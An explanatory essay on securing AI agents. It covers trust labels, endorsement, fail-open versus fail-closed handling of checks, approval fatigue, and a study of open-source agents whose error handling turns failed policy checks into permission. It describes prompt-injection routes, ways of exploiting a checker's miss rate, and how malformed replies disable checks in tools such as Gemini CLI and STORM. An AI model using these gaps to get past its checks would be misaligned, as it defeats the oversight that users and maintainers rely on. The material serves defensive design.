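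An agent's context soon stops being clean. If one in ten of the texts an agent reads is untrusted, and the untrusted ones arrive at random, the chance that its context is still clean after 20 texts is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The issue-sorting agent loses its clean context at the first stranger's issue, as it did under the low-water mark. Memory makes the problem permanent. If the program loads one untrusted note at the start of every run, every run starts untrusted, and every note the agent saves from then on is untrusted too.

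Confidentiality labels also creep, becoming more restrictive as data are combined. In the example from Kolluri and colleagues, adding a third document that only A and D may read would leave no one permitted to read all three, so the agent couldn't show its answer to anyone.

In Girrens and Wang's tests, the label checks stopped about half of all runs, usually because a plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. Many of those plans followed the user's request. The share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured this kind of loss in simulated systems of agents. The size of the systems and the way they divided tools among agents substantially affected the loss, but good design alone could not fully prevent it.

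Given this objection, a developer who adopts the rule and changes nothing else will probably switch it off within a week. The objection doesn't show that the rule is wrong, though, because an agent that has read a stranger's text may be acting on it.

### Keeping labels useful

**An agent can keep untrusted text out of its main context.** In the design that Kolluri and colleagues use, the program stores an untrusted tool result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or to a separate model without tools, while its own context stays trusted. However, it can't adapt its plan to the text unless it opens the variable, which makes its context untrusted for the rest of the run.

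Some answers about the hidden text can be safe enough to show the planning model. Brauchler suggests numbers, choices from a fixed list, and objects other than text. In his example, a shopper asks for a raincoat, a low-privilege model reads the reviews, and the planning model receives only a product number. The choice still depends on untrusted data, so fake reviews can influence which coat the agent recommends, but they can't make it do anything other than recommend a coat.

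Brauchler also recommends **splitting the task** by sending trusted and untrusted work to different models with different privileges. The issue-sorting agent could handle each issue in a separate run that can only post comments, and handle maintainers' requests in runs that never load an issue. One stranger's text then can't affect how the agent handles the next person's issue. But an agent that sees one issue at a time can't spot duplicates, and if a maintainer asks for a fix based on an issue, the agent needs the request and the issue in the same run. Anything one run passes to another also has to keep its trust label.

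A program can use **finer labels**, one for each message or web origin, and then estimate which of these sources affected a given output. *Sightline* (2026) does this for individual tool calls. With an agent built on Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Under a policy that blocked any call with consequences if it carried an untrusted label, none of the 34 attack calls got through, but this result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. Attackers can also target the estimate itself, as the low-weight attack on MemLineage shows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing or altering an input to see whether the agent's action changes, but lists this as an open research problem.

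When an argument's value has a known origin, labelling that argument avoids the need to estimate influence. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule based on the whole context blocked all 13. A second rule checked the origin of each argument and replaced an attacker's value with a trusted source's value where there was one. It allowed nine actions to complete and blocked every attacker's value. This was again a scripted test, and the second rule requires someone to specify which sources may supply each argument of each tool.

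### Endorsement

Sometimes an agent has to act on text from an untrusted source. One way to allow this is endorsement, a deliberate, recorded decision to raise the trust level of a piece of data for a stated purpose. Kolluri and colleagues compare it with approving individual actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to complete a ten-item to-do list from an email. Endorsing the email first takes one decision, whereas the user would have to approve ten separate calls if the agent read it as untrusted text.

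The saving creates a risk because their design relabels the whole email as trusted for the rest of the run. If an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, the agent carries it out without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes endorsement as treating selected data as trusted for a defined purpose, and a program can enforce that limit only if the purpose is specific. For example, a program can check whether an agent is following "Use these four steps to edit the installation guide", but "This issue is fine" is too vague to check.

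Under the propagation rule, a decision to endorse is also an input to whatever follows, so the person making it needs at least the trust level she is granting. In the example project, a maintainer may endorse a stranger's steps for a file change, but the stranger and other contributors may not. The maintainer should read the original text, because a summary of it is as untrusted as the issue. Brauchler warns of a related trick, in which the user sees a question about a friend request but her "yes" authorises a money transfer. The program should therefore build the question from the actual data and purpose, with no wording from the model.

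A record for one endorsement might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Exact text of steps 1 to 4 in issue 812, with a hash |
| Change of level | From stranger to maintainer |
| Purpose | Edit `docs/install.md` |
| Endorsed by | The maintainer's account number |
| Valid for | This run |
| Reason | She followed the steps on a clean machine |

The hash, a short fingerprint of the text, detects edits to an issue. If the author changes a step after the maintainer has read it, the hash no longer matches and the endorsement lapses. When the run ends, notes that the model wrote from the endorsed steps should return to the trust level the steps had before endorsement. Otherwise, a permission for one file would become a permanent entry in memory.

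Confidentiality has a counterpart called declassification, which widens the set of permitted readers. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of their agent because whether private data may be sent out depends so much on the situation, and they prefer to ask for approval of each call. For the private security reports, a maintainer would approve the exact comment before the agent posts it.

### Why a model should not endorse

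A model could act as a judge, checking texts faster than a person and approving those that look harmless. The first problem is that the judge has to read the attacker's text, so under the propagation rule its verdict gets the same low label as the text and can't justify a higher one. In practice, an injection can target the judge as well as the agent. Ouyang and Hou put the text into a data structure, tell their judge that everything there is data, and limit the length. They still count a manipulated judge among the remaining risks.

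A system also shouldn't trust data just because it looks harmless. An invoice with an attacker's account number looks just like one with the supplier's, and a false download address contains no suspicious instruction. Brauchler argues more generally that safe and dangerous inputs are not mutually exclusive.

Even a good judge makes errors that an attacker can look for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a checker correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers can exploit the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who filed 100 issues would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who learned from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts.

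A model's opinion can help if it has no power to raise a label. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for blocking malicious text that spreads between agents, a model may point out the relevant passage as evidence, but its explanation can't authorise a release. *APPA* allows software to assign labels, but only up to a ceiling declared in advance. The maintainers could likewise let a model mark suspicious notes in the agent's memory, or lower a note's label on its own. The program would require a maintainer's account number in the record before raising a label.

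## Deciding what happens when a check gives no answer

Suppose a stranger's issue leads the model to propose a change to the project's installation guide. Before writing the file, the program checks whether a maintainer has endorsed the change. If the check finds no endorsement, the program rejects the change. But the check may also time out without establishing whether anyone endorsed it. Trust labels don't determine what the program should do then, so the maintainers have to decide in advance, as part of the agent's failure behaviour.

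### Refusals, wrong answers and missing answers

A check can reject an action, return a wrong answer, or return no valid answer. Code often handles all three the same way, although they call for different responses.

A refusal means that the check worked. The program should not submit the same action again, because a check that uses a model might approve it on a later attempt. Suppose a checker misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent across attempts. A program that submits each action up to three times, stopping at the first approval, would let through 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, of the dangerous ones. The agent may still propose a different action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that works this way, with a model reviewing actions in place of the user. The agent receives a reason for each refusal and can look for a safer approach.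 After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to a person. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also give the agent feedback and a limited number of retries, then block the call permanently and send a person the full history.

The program can't tell a wrong answer from a right one when it arrives, so only testing can show how common wrong answers are. Reducing misses usually increases false blocks, and vice versa. The 17% in the example is Anthropic's own figure, based on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A faster, more cautious first stage missed only 6.6% of them, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that when the information available to a check is fixed, no rule can push false blocks below a certain minimum for a given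 rate of misses.

With a missing answer, the program at least knows that something went wrong, so its developers can plan for it.

| Form | In the issue-sorting agent | Would a retry help? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The account lookup doesn't reply within ten seconds | Often |
| Service error | The issue website returns an error code | Often |
| Unreadable reply | A model asked for "allow" or "block" writes a paragraph instead | Sometimes |
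| Missing label | A note in memory dates from before the maintainers introduced labels | No |
| Missing configuration | Nobody has entered the maintainers' account numbers | No |
| Unverifiable signature | A message has a signature, but the program has no key to verify it with | No |

A signature that fails verification counts as a refusal. When the program can't verify a signature, the signature is no evidence of who sent the message, so OpenClaw was wrong to accept Telnyx's notices when it had no key.

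### Possible responses

| Response | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | No unchecked request has any effect | Work stops, and stopping can be harmful |
| Drop the source and continue | One faulty source doesn't hold up the whole task | The result may be incomplete without anyone noticing |
| Continue with read-only tools | The agent can still gather information and prepare a proposal | Some tools that read can also send data out |
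| Retry | Many faults pass within seconds | It costs time and can't supply a missing key or label |
| Ask a person | She may know what the check couldn't find out | She may be away, or approve without reading |
| Proceed and log | Work continues and leaves a record | The effect comes before anyone reads the log |

Dropping a source works only if the model hasn't read it yet. If the program can't identify the author of one comment on an issue, it can leave that comment out of the prompt, and it should tell the maintainers. Once the model has read the comment, leaving it out of later prompts doesn't remove its influence on what the model has already written.

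Even a read-only tool can leak private data, because a request for a web page can carry the data in its address. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed recorded agent runs and examined 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule that asked for approval only before writing actions would have caught that action in 18 runs. Extending the rule to web requests made after the agent had read data would have caught it in all 29, and needed only nine more approvals over 1,209 harmless runs. The sample is small and excludes 18 successful attacks whose decisive action was unclear, but the result is a good reason to leave the web tool out of any read-only mode.

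Logging an action or warning about it does not block it, though either can easily be mistaken for protection. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs got Manus, a commercial agent, to run code from an email through a flaw that no longer exists. Manus notified the owner only after the code had run. A warning that late helps only if someone can still undo the effect. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found that some programs proceed without their developers having chosen this, because the error-handling code treats a failed check as permission.

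### PolicyGuard blocks on every error

In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) chose the strictest response. Before a developer's prompt reaches a coding agent, their program checks it for passwords, personal data and confidential business information. A separate model compares the prompt with a written policy and returns "allow", "block" or "review". The program blocks the prompt if this model takes longer than ten seconds, if the service returns an error, or if the reply is unreadable or contains an unknown verdict. Park and colleagues accept some wrongly blocked prompts because these only inconvenience a developer, while a leaked secret can't be taken back.

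The timeout leaves plenty of room for normal replies. Half of them arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds.

In the main test, PolicyGuard missed 13 of 368 sensitive texts and blocked 17 of 559 harmless ones. All 30 errors were wrong answers, and blocking texts when a check fails would not have prevented the 13 misses. Another 93 replies, about 10%, were not in the required format. Under the design's rule, the program should have blocked those texts, but Park and colleagues used a fallback that extracted a verdict from the malformed replies, so their results are for a more lenient program than the one they designed. The strict version would have blocked about a tenth of the texts only because the replies were malformed, and developers would probably have switched it off. A fallback is reasonable if it accepts only replies that contain exactly one recognised verdict and blocks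 the text otherwise.

### AuthGuard-R keeps a few actions available

Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults assume that refusal is safe. Massacci disputes this assumption, and it can fail for robots. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots whose plans come from an LLM. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, and the gate checks each proposed action against it. The gate refuses ordinary actions if the signature is invalid, a field is missing, the robot's state data is out of date, or the checking code crashes.

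If the gate fails while a robot arm is pressing against a person, the arm must still be able to release the pressure. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore allow a small set of emergency actions that operators approve in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for when each action applies. Every command must also pass through the gate to reach the motors, so that the robot doesn't carry out the model's unchecked proposals if the gate crashes.

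The conditions need as much care as the list. In an early test, the gate accepted a return to base that the researchers had meant to allow only when the battery was low. They had left that condition out of the mission, so the policy was wrong even though the gate enforced it correctly. No failure behaviour would have caught the error, because the gate did give an answer.

In 240 attack trials, two models proposed 109 unauthorised actions and the gate refused them all, which supports the ordinary checks. The trials used neither a physical robot nor a full simulator, and Chepuri and Srivastava report no test in which the gate itself failed, so the emergency set is a sensible proposal that still lacks supporting evidence.

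Ray's theory proves that blocking is a safe default for any policy about what must never happen, but it assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the world. This is nearly true of an unsent prompt but false of a moving arm, which helps to show where the two designs differ. The issue-sorting agent is closer to PolicyGuard, and its emergency set could consist of ending the run and sending the maintainers a fixed message that they wrote themselves.

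### Whether the effect can be undone

PolicyGuard's argument depends on disclosure being permanent, so a general rule has to separate permanent effects from temporary ones. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

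A public comment fails the third condition because people may have read it before it is deleted. Some actions that fail these conditions can still be compensated. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a mistaken notification, which can be followed by a cancellation, and contrasts it with a completed financial settlement, which can't be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi treat any tool call they don't recognise as irreversible. A saved copy can move an action into a more lenient class, but only if the program confirms the save before making the call.

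The same tool can have both kinds of effect. If the agent overwrites the installation guide, a maintainer can restore the old text. If it overwrites the build script, an automated build may send the result to users before anyone looks.

Restoring a saved copy of a file can erase edits that someone else has made in the meantime, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Before it restores a file, the program should therefore check that the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit.

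People also disagree about what counts as reversible. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools from their draft list, his ratings matched the list for 75, were stricter for 67 and more lenient for six. He mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so the comparison is weak evidence of which ratings are right. The disagreement still suggests that maintainers should record why they call an action reversible, so that someone else can challenge it.

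### A rule based on trust and reversibility

Let p be the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, H the harm it would do, and C the cost of holding it back. Blocking is better if

pH > C

Suppose one unchecked comment in 1,000 would leak a private security report, and a leak would take the maintainers 200 hours of emergency work to handle. The expected harm per comment is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, so blocking a comment is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than losing 12 minutes of work. The trust level of the sources mainly affects p, the probability of harm, and reversibility affects H, the size of the harm. For moving robots, C, the harm done by blocking, can be very large. An attacker may try to make a check unavailable, so p can be much higher during a failure than on an ordinary day.

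Maintainers can rarely estimate these numbers, but they can put the same reasoning into a table. It applies after any useful retry has failed.

| Least trusted influence on the call | Only reads, and sends nothing out | Can be undone exactly | Can't be undone, or nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer | Proceed and log | Save a copy, proceed and log | Ask a maintainer |
| Anyone else | Proceed with public data only | Block and queue | Block and queue |

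The row depends on everything the model has read, as under the propagation rule, not only on who made the request. If the failed check was supposed to establish the trust level, the program uses the row for the lower level. It therefore treats unlabeled input as untrusted unless the framework supplies a default, as Microsoft's does, and it treats a message from a supposed maintainer as a stranger's if it can't verify the sender.

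Suppose a maintainer asks for a correction to the installation guide, and the check for damaging edits times out. The program saves a copy and makes the change. If she requests a change to the build script instead, the program requires her to confirm the exact edit. If a stranger's issue has influenced either edit, the program holds it until the check works again. This applies even to the guide, because a saved copy helps only if someone notices the bad edit, and while the maintainer will probably look at a change she requested, it's possible that nobody will look at one a stranger caused.

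Notes for the agent's memory need similar caution, because later runs may act on a false note before a maintainer deletes it. If the program can't determine a note's label, it can store the note separately and load it only after someone has reviewed it.

The boundaries in the table are matters of judgement. *Parallax* (2026), a design for separating an agent's reasoning from its actions, is stricter about effects on outside systems and recommends that a person approve irreversible ones even when every check is working.

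### What failures cost

Suppose a check gives no valid answer on 0.5% of calls and a task makes 20 calls. If failures are independent, the chance that a task meets at least one is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With one retry, a call goes unanswered only if both attempts fail, and the chance of that is 0.005², or 0.000025. The share of tasks affected falls from nearly one in ten to 1 − (1 − 0.000025)²⁰, which is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

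The improvement depends on the retry's outcome being independent of the first attempt's. If the retry fails with probability r after a failed first attempt, the share of tasks affected is 1 − (1 − 0.005r)²⁰.

| Chance that the retry also fails (r) | Tasks that meet a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent failures) | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 100% (the service stays down) | 9.5% |

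The last row still assumes that calls within a task fail independently, which they don't in an outage. The same 0.5% average could come from a single 3.6-hour outage in a 30-day month. Most tasks that month would have no failures, but every call made during the outage would fail. The average failure rate is therefore of little use to the maintainers unless they also record when the failures happened.

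Retries also take time. With a ten-second limit and one retry, an unanswered call takes 20 seconds, so a task that made 20 calls during an outage would spend almost seven minutes waiting. The program should end the run after a few failures in a row, perhaps three.

Unreadable replies can disrupt more tasks than outages do. If a checker's replies were malformed 10% of the time, as PolicyGuard's were, and the program blocked the call each time, 88% of 20-call tasks would be blocked at least once. One retry would reduce that to 18%, if its failures were independent of the first attempt's. Changing the model might remove the problem but weaken detection. Two other models that Park and colleagues tried always used the right format, but they caught only 89.7% and 86.4% of sensitive texts, compared with 96.5% for the main model. A developer who compared the models only by their logged format errors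 would therefore choose a worse detector.

### Approval prompts that people stop reading

When a check gives no answer, the system can ask the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and asks the user whenever a rule is missing, a model's classification is invalid or uncertain, or a service fails. The protection depends on whether the user reads the question.

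Evidence suggests that many users approve dangerous commands when prompted for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

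Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own files were at risk, which may have made them careless from the start. Carelessness from the start doesn't readily explain the decline over a session. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline may reflect differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

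Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. This rate alone is weak evidence that they approve carelessly, because most of the commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Other studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

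Fatigue doesn't fully explain why people approve actions they didn't request. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group judged every action separately. Another first set rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Most of its rules were set to "ask", and of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 at the time. Some may have considered the extra actions acceptable, and mistakes in the simulation had no consequences for them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds habit and delivery pressure as possible reasons for repeated approval.

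Outages are the danger for the issue-sorting agent. A maintainer will see few of these questions, and may well read them, if failures are rare and a retry usually works. But during an outage every call produces a question, and she soon reaches the point where Anthropic's testers caught one dangerous command in 20. Ending the run after three failures in a row replaces those questions with one message.

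The question should state which check gave no answer, what the action would change, and whether anyone could undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone. There should be no "always allow" button, because the permission would remain after a fault that lasted only ten minutes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices silently widen what the agent may do.

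There may be nobody available to answer. Anthropic's coding agent ends its process if it reaches its limit on refusals while running without a user interface. The issue-sorting agent can do the same at night, leaving the issue in the queue until a maintainer is awake.

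## How error handling turns a refusal into permission

A rule such as "block and queue" works only if the program detects that a check has failed. Suppose the issue-sorting agent uses a function that looks up whether a maintainer has endorsed a change. To keep the agent from crashing when the website is slow, the function's author made it catch every error and return "allow". During an outage, the code that writes files receives "allow" and writes the file. It can't apply the maintainers' rule for missing answers, because the function returns the same value for an error as for an approval.

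*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (October 2026) provides the best evidence on how common such mistakes are. The study, which found programs treating failed checks as permission, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. For each, it assessed what the program needs to guarantee around the call and how much of that the code does guarantee.

### Finding checks that don't exist

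A missing check is hard to find because nothing in the code shows that it is missing, and someone who reads the code first tends to accept its omissions. The researchers therefore used separate LLM agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and limited what each could see.

1. Software that reads code without running it found 1,226 places that might call a model. An agent inspected each one, which left 496 call sites.
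2. A specification agent described the job of each call site: what goes in, what comes out, and what the program does with the result. Every statement had to stay true even if someone replaced the current prompt, parser and checks.
3. A derivation agent saw only this description. It listed ways the job could go wrong and proposed constraints to prevent them. It kept a constraint only if it could name a failure that would occur without it, and if the constraint rejected no legitimate result and repeated no other.
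4. An extraction agent saw only the code. It listed the constraints that the program enforces, with the file and line for each.
5. A comparison agent matched the two lists. It marked each expected constraint as satisfied, partial, misplaced, missing or conflicting. "Conflicting" means that the program permits what the constraint forbids.

Suppose a call site asks a model whether the issue-sorting agent may publish a comment. The derivation agent might propose, from the description alone, that the code should publish only after a clear "yes". If the extraction agent finds that the code publishes after any reply except "no", the comparison agent reports a conflict.

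The researchers call the constraints for one job its contract. They ended up with 2,699 expected constraints and 5,017 that the programs enforce in some form.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgements. Two judged each item independently and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They checked every expected constraint without seeing the code, but checked only a sample from the two largest steps. Agreement was between 0.91 and 0.99 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa was much lower for some judgements, at 0.60 for the expected constraints and 0.33 for whether a description was free of details from the code. The researchers point out that kappa can be low when nearly every item is correct.

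High agreement mostly means that both reviewers accepted what a model had written. It is weaker evidence that people starting from scratch would have written the same constraints, and the researchers acknowledge that other analysts might choose slightly different ones. The expected contract is therefore a careful judgement about what each program needs. It doesn't seem to be a copy of the code, because 15% of the expected constraints had no counterpart in the code.

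### Three strengths of assurance

The study also grades how firmly a program upholds each constraint. Here are the three grades, applied to a rule that the issue-sorting agent must not change the build script:

| Strength | How the program upholds the rule | What can break it | In the example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | It asks the model to comply and never verifies that it did | A model error or injected text | The instructions tell the model to leave the build script alone |
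| Code-checked | It tests the model's output and rejects or repairs a violation | A bug in the check | The program compares the file path with a list of protected files |
| Capability-bound | It gives the model no means of breaking the rule | Nothing, according to the researchers | The file tool runs under an account that can't write to the build script |

The last grade assumes that nobody restores the capability by accident, for example by changing the account's permissions.

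Programs enforced 70.5% of their own constraints with checks in code and 7.6% by withholding a capability. The rest were only instructions to the model. The programs never verified 67% of the constraints in their prompts. Code can't verify some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but ordinary code could have checked 268 of them, which concerned form. For example, TradingAgents, a system in which several models discuss investments, prompts one model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code only checks that the reply contains a tool call.

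According to the study, some constraints required withholding a capability, but programs did so for only a quarter of them. For another 40%, programs used a check in code instead, and for 8%, a request in the prompt.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

Only 26 of the 492 call sites, or 5.3%, met their whole contract, and the programs did not fully meet 63% of the expected constraints. They would still look well protected by the usual standard of an audit, because 82% of the call sites have checks in code both before and after the call. Most of the unmet constraints were partly met, by a check that covered some values or paths and missed others. Programs often checked a reply's format but not whether its content was acceptable, for instance whether the model had chosen a tool that the program had offered it.

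The 5.3% pass rate makes the programs look worse than they are, because a job passes only if its program meets every expected constraint. A typical job had four. If a program meets each with a probability of 37%, independently of the others, it meets all four about 2% of the time (0.37⁴). Even at 90% per constraint, only 66% of such jobs would pass. The pass rate also gives a missing test for an empty reply the same weight as a missing test for permission.

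More worryingly, programs protected important calls only slightly better than others. Of the results that models returned, 48% decided what the program did next or ran as code, and in 73% of those cases no person saw the result before it took effect. Call sites with such results failed to meet 61% of their constraints, compared with 66% elsewhere.

One reason may be that developers put more effort into keeping the program running than into limiting what a model's reply could make it do. After a model replied, the most common mechanisms in code extracted the usable part of the reply (557 constraints) or handled errors and retried (479). Only 114 compared a value with a permitted list or range.

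All 40 projects are open source and have more than 5,000 stars on GitHub. The study excludes frameworks for building agents, and closed commercial products may do better or worse. OpenAI's Codex has only two call sites, while six projects have 42% of the total. This imbalance doesn't seem to distort the main result, because the median project failed to meet 64% of its constraints, almost the same as the overall rate. Failure rates for individual projects ranged from 33% to 85%.

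### Patterns that concern trust and failure

The researchers sorted the 1,697 gaps by cause and found ten recurring patterns. Six of them bear directly on how a program treats untrusted input or failed checks:

| Pattern | What the program does | Gaps | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open handling | Replaces an invalid reply with a default, or passes a failure on as a normal result | 146 | 30 | Gemini CLI allows a tool call when its policy check fails |
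| Unvalidated action | Carries out an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 28 | Goose accepts names of tools it hadn't offered |
| Path-dependent check | Checks the main path and misses another | 101 | 28 | SWE-agent limits replies to one action in only one of its formats |
| Faulty request assembly | Alters the input or doesn't mark it off from the instructions | 93 | 27 | PentAGI puts raw tool output into the prompt |
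| Over-broad authority | Gives the model more tools than the job needs | 90 | 27 | OpenManus lets its planner delete plans |
| Prompt-only check | Leaves to the prompt what code should check | 43 | 12 | Gemini CLI trusts a model's "no change" flag |

The other four patterns are calls made without checking their inputs, vague prompts, incomplete format checks and unchecked content.

The study uses "fail-open handling" more broadly than a security policy would. For example, it counts JARVIS, a system that assigns parts of a task to other AI models, because JARVIS treats any reply without a "yes" as a decision to use no tool, which is a cautious default. The total of 146 fail-open gaps therefore overstates how often programs turn an error into permission. A narrower count includes only the 57 marked as conflicting, where the program permits something the contract forbids.

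A program can also fail open without an error. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. When the model replies, the code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model writes "no" in lower case or declines to discuss the topic. The code does reject the topic if the request to the model fails, so STORM's developers had thought about errors, but they hadn't considered a reply that was neither of the two they asked for. If the code had tested for "Yes" instead, it would have rejected the topic after any unexpected reply.

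### Gemini CLI's optional policy check

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional check in which a second model evaluates whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The second model must return allow, deny or "ask the user".

Five of the check's six return paths allow the call, including those for an empty reply, a reply that the program can't parse and a failed request. A denial requires a reply that the program can parse. If a tool has no policy, the check prompts the model to judge the call against an empty one.

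Here is the logic in simplified form:

```
check_policy(call):
    policy = policy for call.tool, or an empty policy
    try:
        reply = ask_model(call, policy)
    if the request fails:
        return ALLOW
    if reply is empty or unreadable:
        return ALLOW
    return the verdict in reply

guard(call):
    try:
        return check_policy(call)
    if check_policy raises an error:
        return DENY
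```

Gemini CLI has two later guards like the one in the last line, each of which blocks the call if a checker raises an error. Neither blocks the call after an error from the model, because the policy check has already converted that error to `ALLOW`, which is indistinguishable from a real approval. A reviewer who read only the guards would wrongly conclude that the program fails closed.

A repair mostly removes code:

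```
check_policy(call):
    policy = policy for call.tool
    if there is no policy:
        raise NO_ANSWER
    reply = ask_model(call, policy)
    if reply is not exactly ALLOW, DENY or ASK_USER:
        raise NO_ANSWER
    return reply
```

A failed request now raises its own error, which reaches the guard along with `NO_ANSWER`, and the existing guard blocks the call. A developer who prefers another response, such as asking the user, can add it to the guard, where the code can still detect that the check gave no answer.

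The developers may have had a reason for the original version. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists a setting that fits the study's description, `security.enableConseca`. It is off by default, and Google describes it as "an additional layer of protection against unintended actions". If this layer fails, the other protections remain, and users can keep using their agent when the second model is unavailable. That is reasonable for an experiment, but someone who turns the setting on expects it to work and gets no sign that it has stopped. An attacker who found a way to make the second model's reply unreadable could turn the check off.

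Google doesn't appear to have announced a repair. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists none in versions 0.55.1 to 0.64.0, the last dated 14 October 2026. A change to "safety checkers" in version 0.58.0 concerns how a configuration file declares them. Release notes can omit a repair or describe it in general terms, so anyone who relies on the setting would need to check the current code. The researchers may not have reported this fault to Google. They reported the faults they triggered in runtime tests, which excluded faults that need a non-default setting.

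The same project also used to treat a missing answer as approval. Gemini CLI checks whether a folder is trusted before loading the folder's own settings. In automated runs, where nobody can answer a question about trust, it used to trust the folder automatically, according to an advisory published by the security company Miggo. Automated runs now need explicit trust.

The advisory also covers `--yolo`, a mode in which the agent acts without asking for approval. In this mode the program ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, so the agent could run any command even if the list allowed only `echo`. The project changed this behaviour in version 0.39.1. One example of risky use in the advisory is automated sorting of issues from outside users, which is the issue-sorting agent's whole job.

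Developers kept fixing folder trust after that. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) list a fix for runs without a user interface in version 0.41.0 and another for the server that connects agents in version 0.53.0. Releasebot lists a third fix, in version 0.59.0, that makes folder trust fail closed. As with OpenClaw's separately written adapters, developers had to correct the same kind of decision in several places.

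### Testing the gaps at runtime

A gap in a contract does harm only if a later part of the program acts on the bad reply. The researchers checked all 1,697 gaps by hand for this. They excluded 1,407, for example because another check stopped the bad value or because nothing important used it. For 114 of the remaining 290, adding the missing constraint would break or narrow the path to harm. These 114 gaps came from 60 distinct mechanisms, each with one cause and one place where the harm occurs.

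For each mechanism, the researchers first fed the harmful value directly to the program's own code. They then tried up to ten wordings to get a real model, deepseek-v4-flash, to produce that value. They triggered 38 of the 60 mechanisms, including two that needed no model.

In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine correctly denied a dangerous click in every run. No error occurred, but the code that carries out clicks never read the denial, and the click went ahead in four out of five runs.

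Codewhale, a coding agent, runs part of a reply as Python if the reply contains a certain marker. In one test, the model refused the attacker's request and mentioned the marker while explaining why. Codewhale then ran two fragments of this refusal as code, though the attacker's own code never ran.

Some mechanisms work without an attacker. When JARVIS had no suitable tools to offer, the model invented a tool name that happened to exist in the full catalogue, and JARVIS accepted it in all five runs.

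The researchers then wrote the smallest patch they could for each of the 38 mechanisms. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. Enforcing the expected constraint stopped the original attack every time and a variant of it in 35 cases. It closed 23 mechanisms completely. The other 15 still carried some risk, often because a fixed rule couldn't check the meaning of a reply or because the program's sandbox was weak. The researchers could run the projects' existing tests on 19 of the patched mechanisms, and all the tests passed.

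They also tried labelling untrusted text in the prompt for three mechanisms. Labelling removed the effect in one and left it unchanged in another, while the third had shown no effect to begin with. The sample is tiny, but the result supports ranking a check in code above a request to the model.

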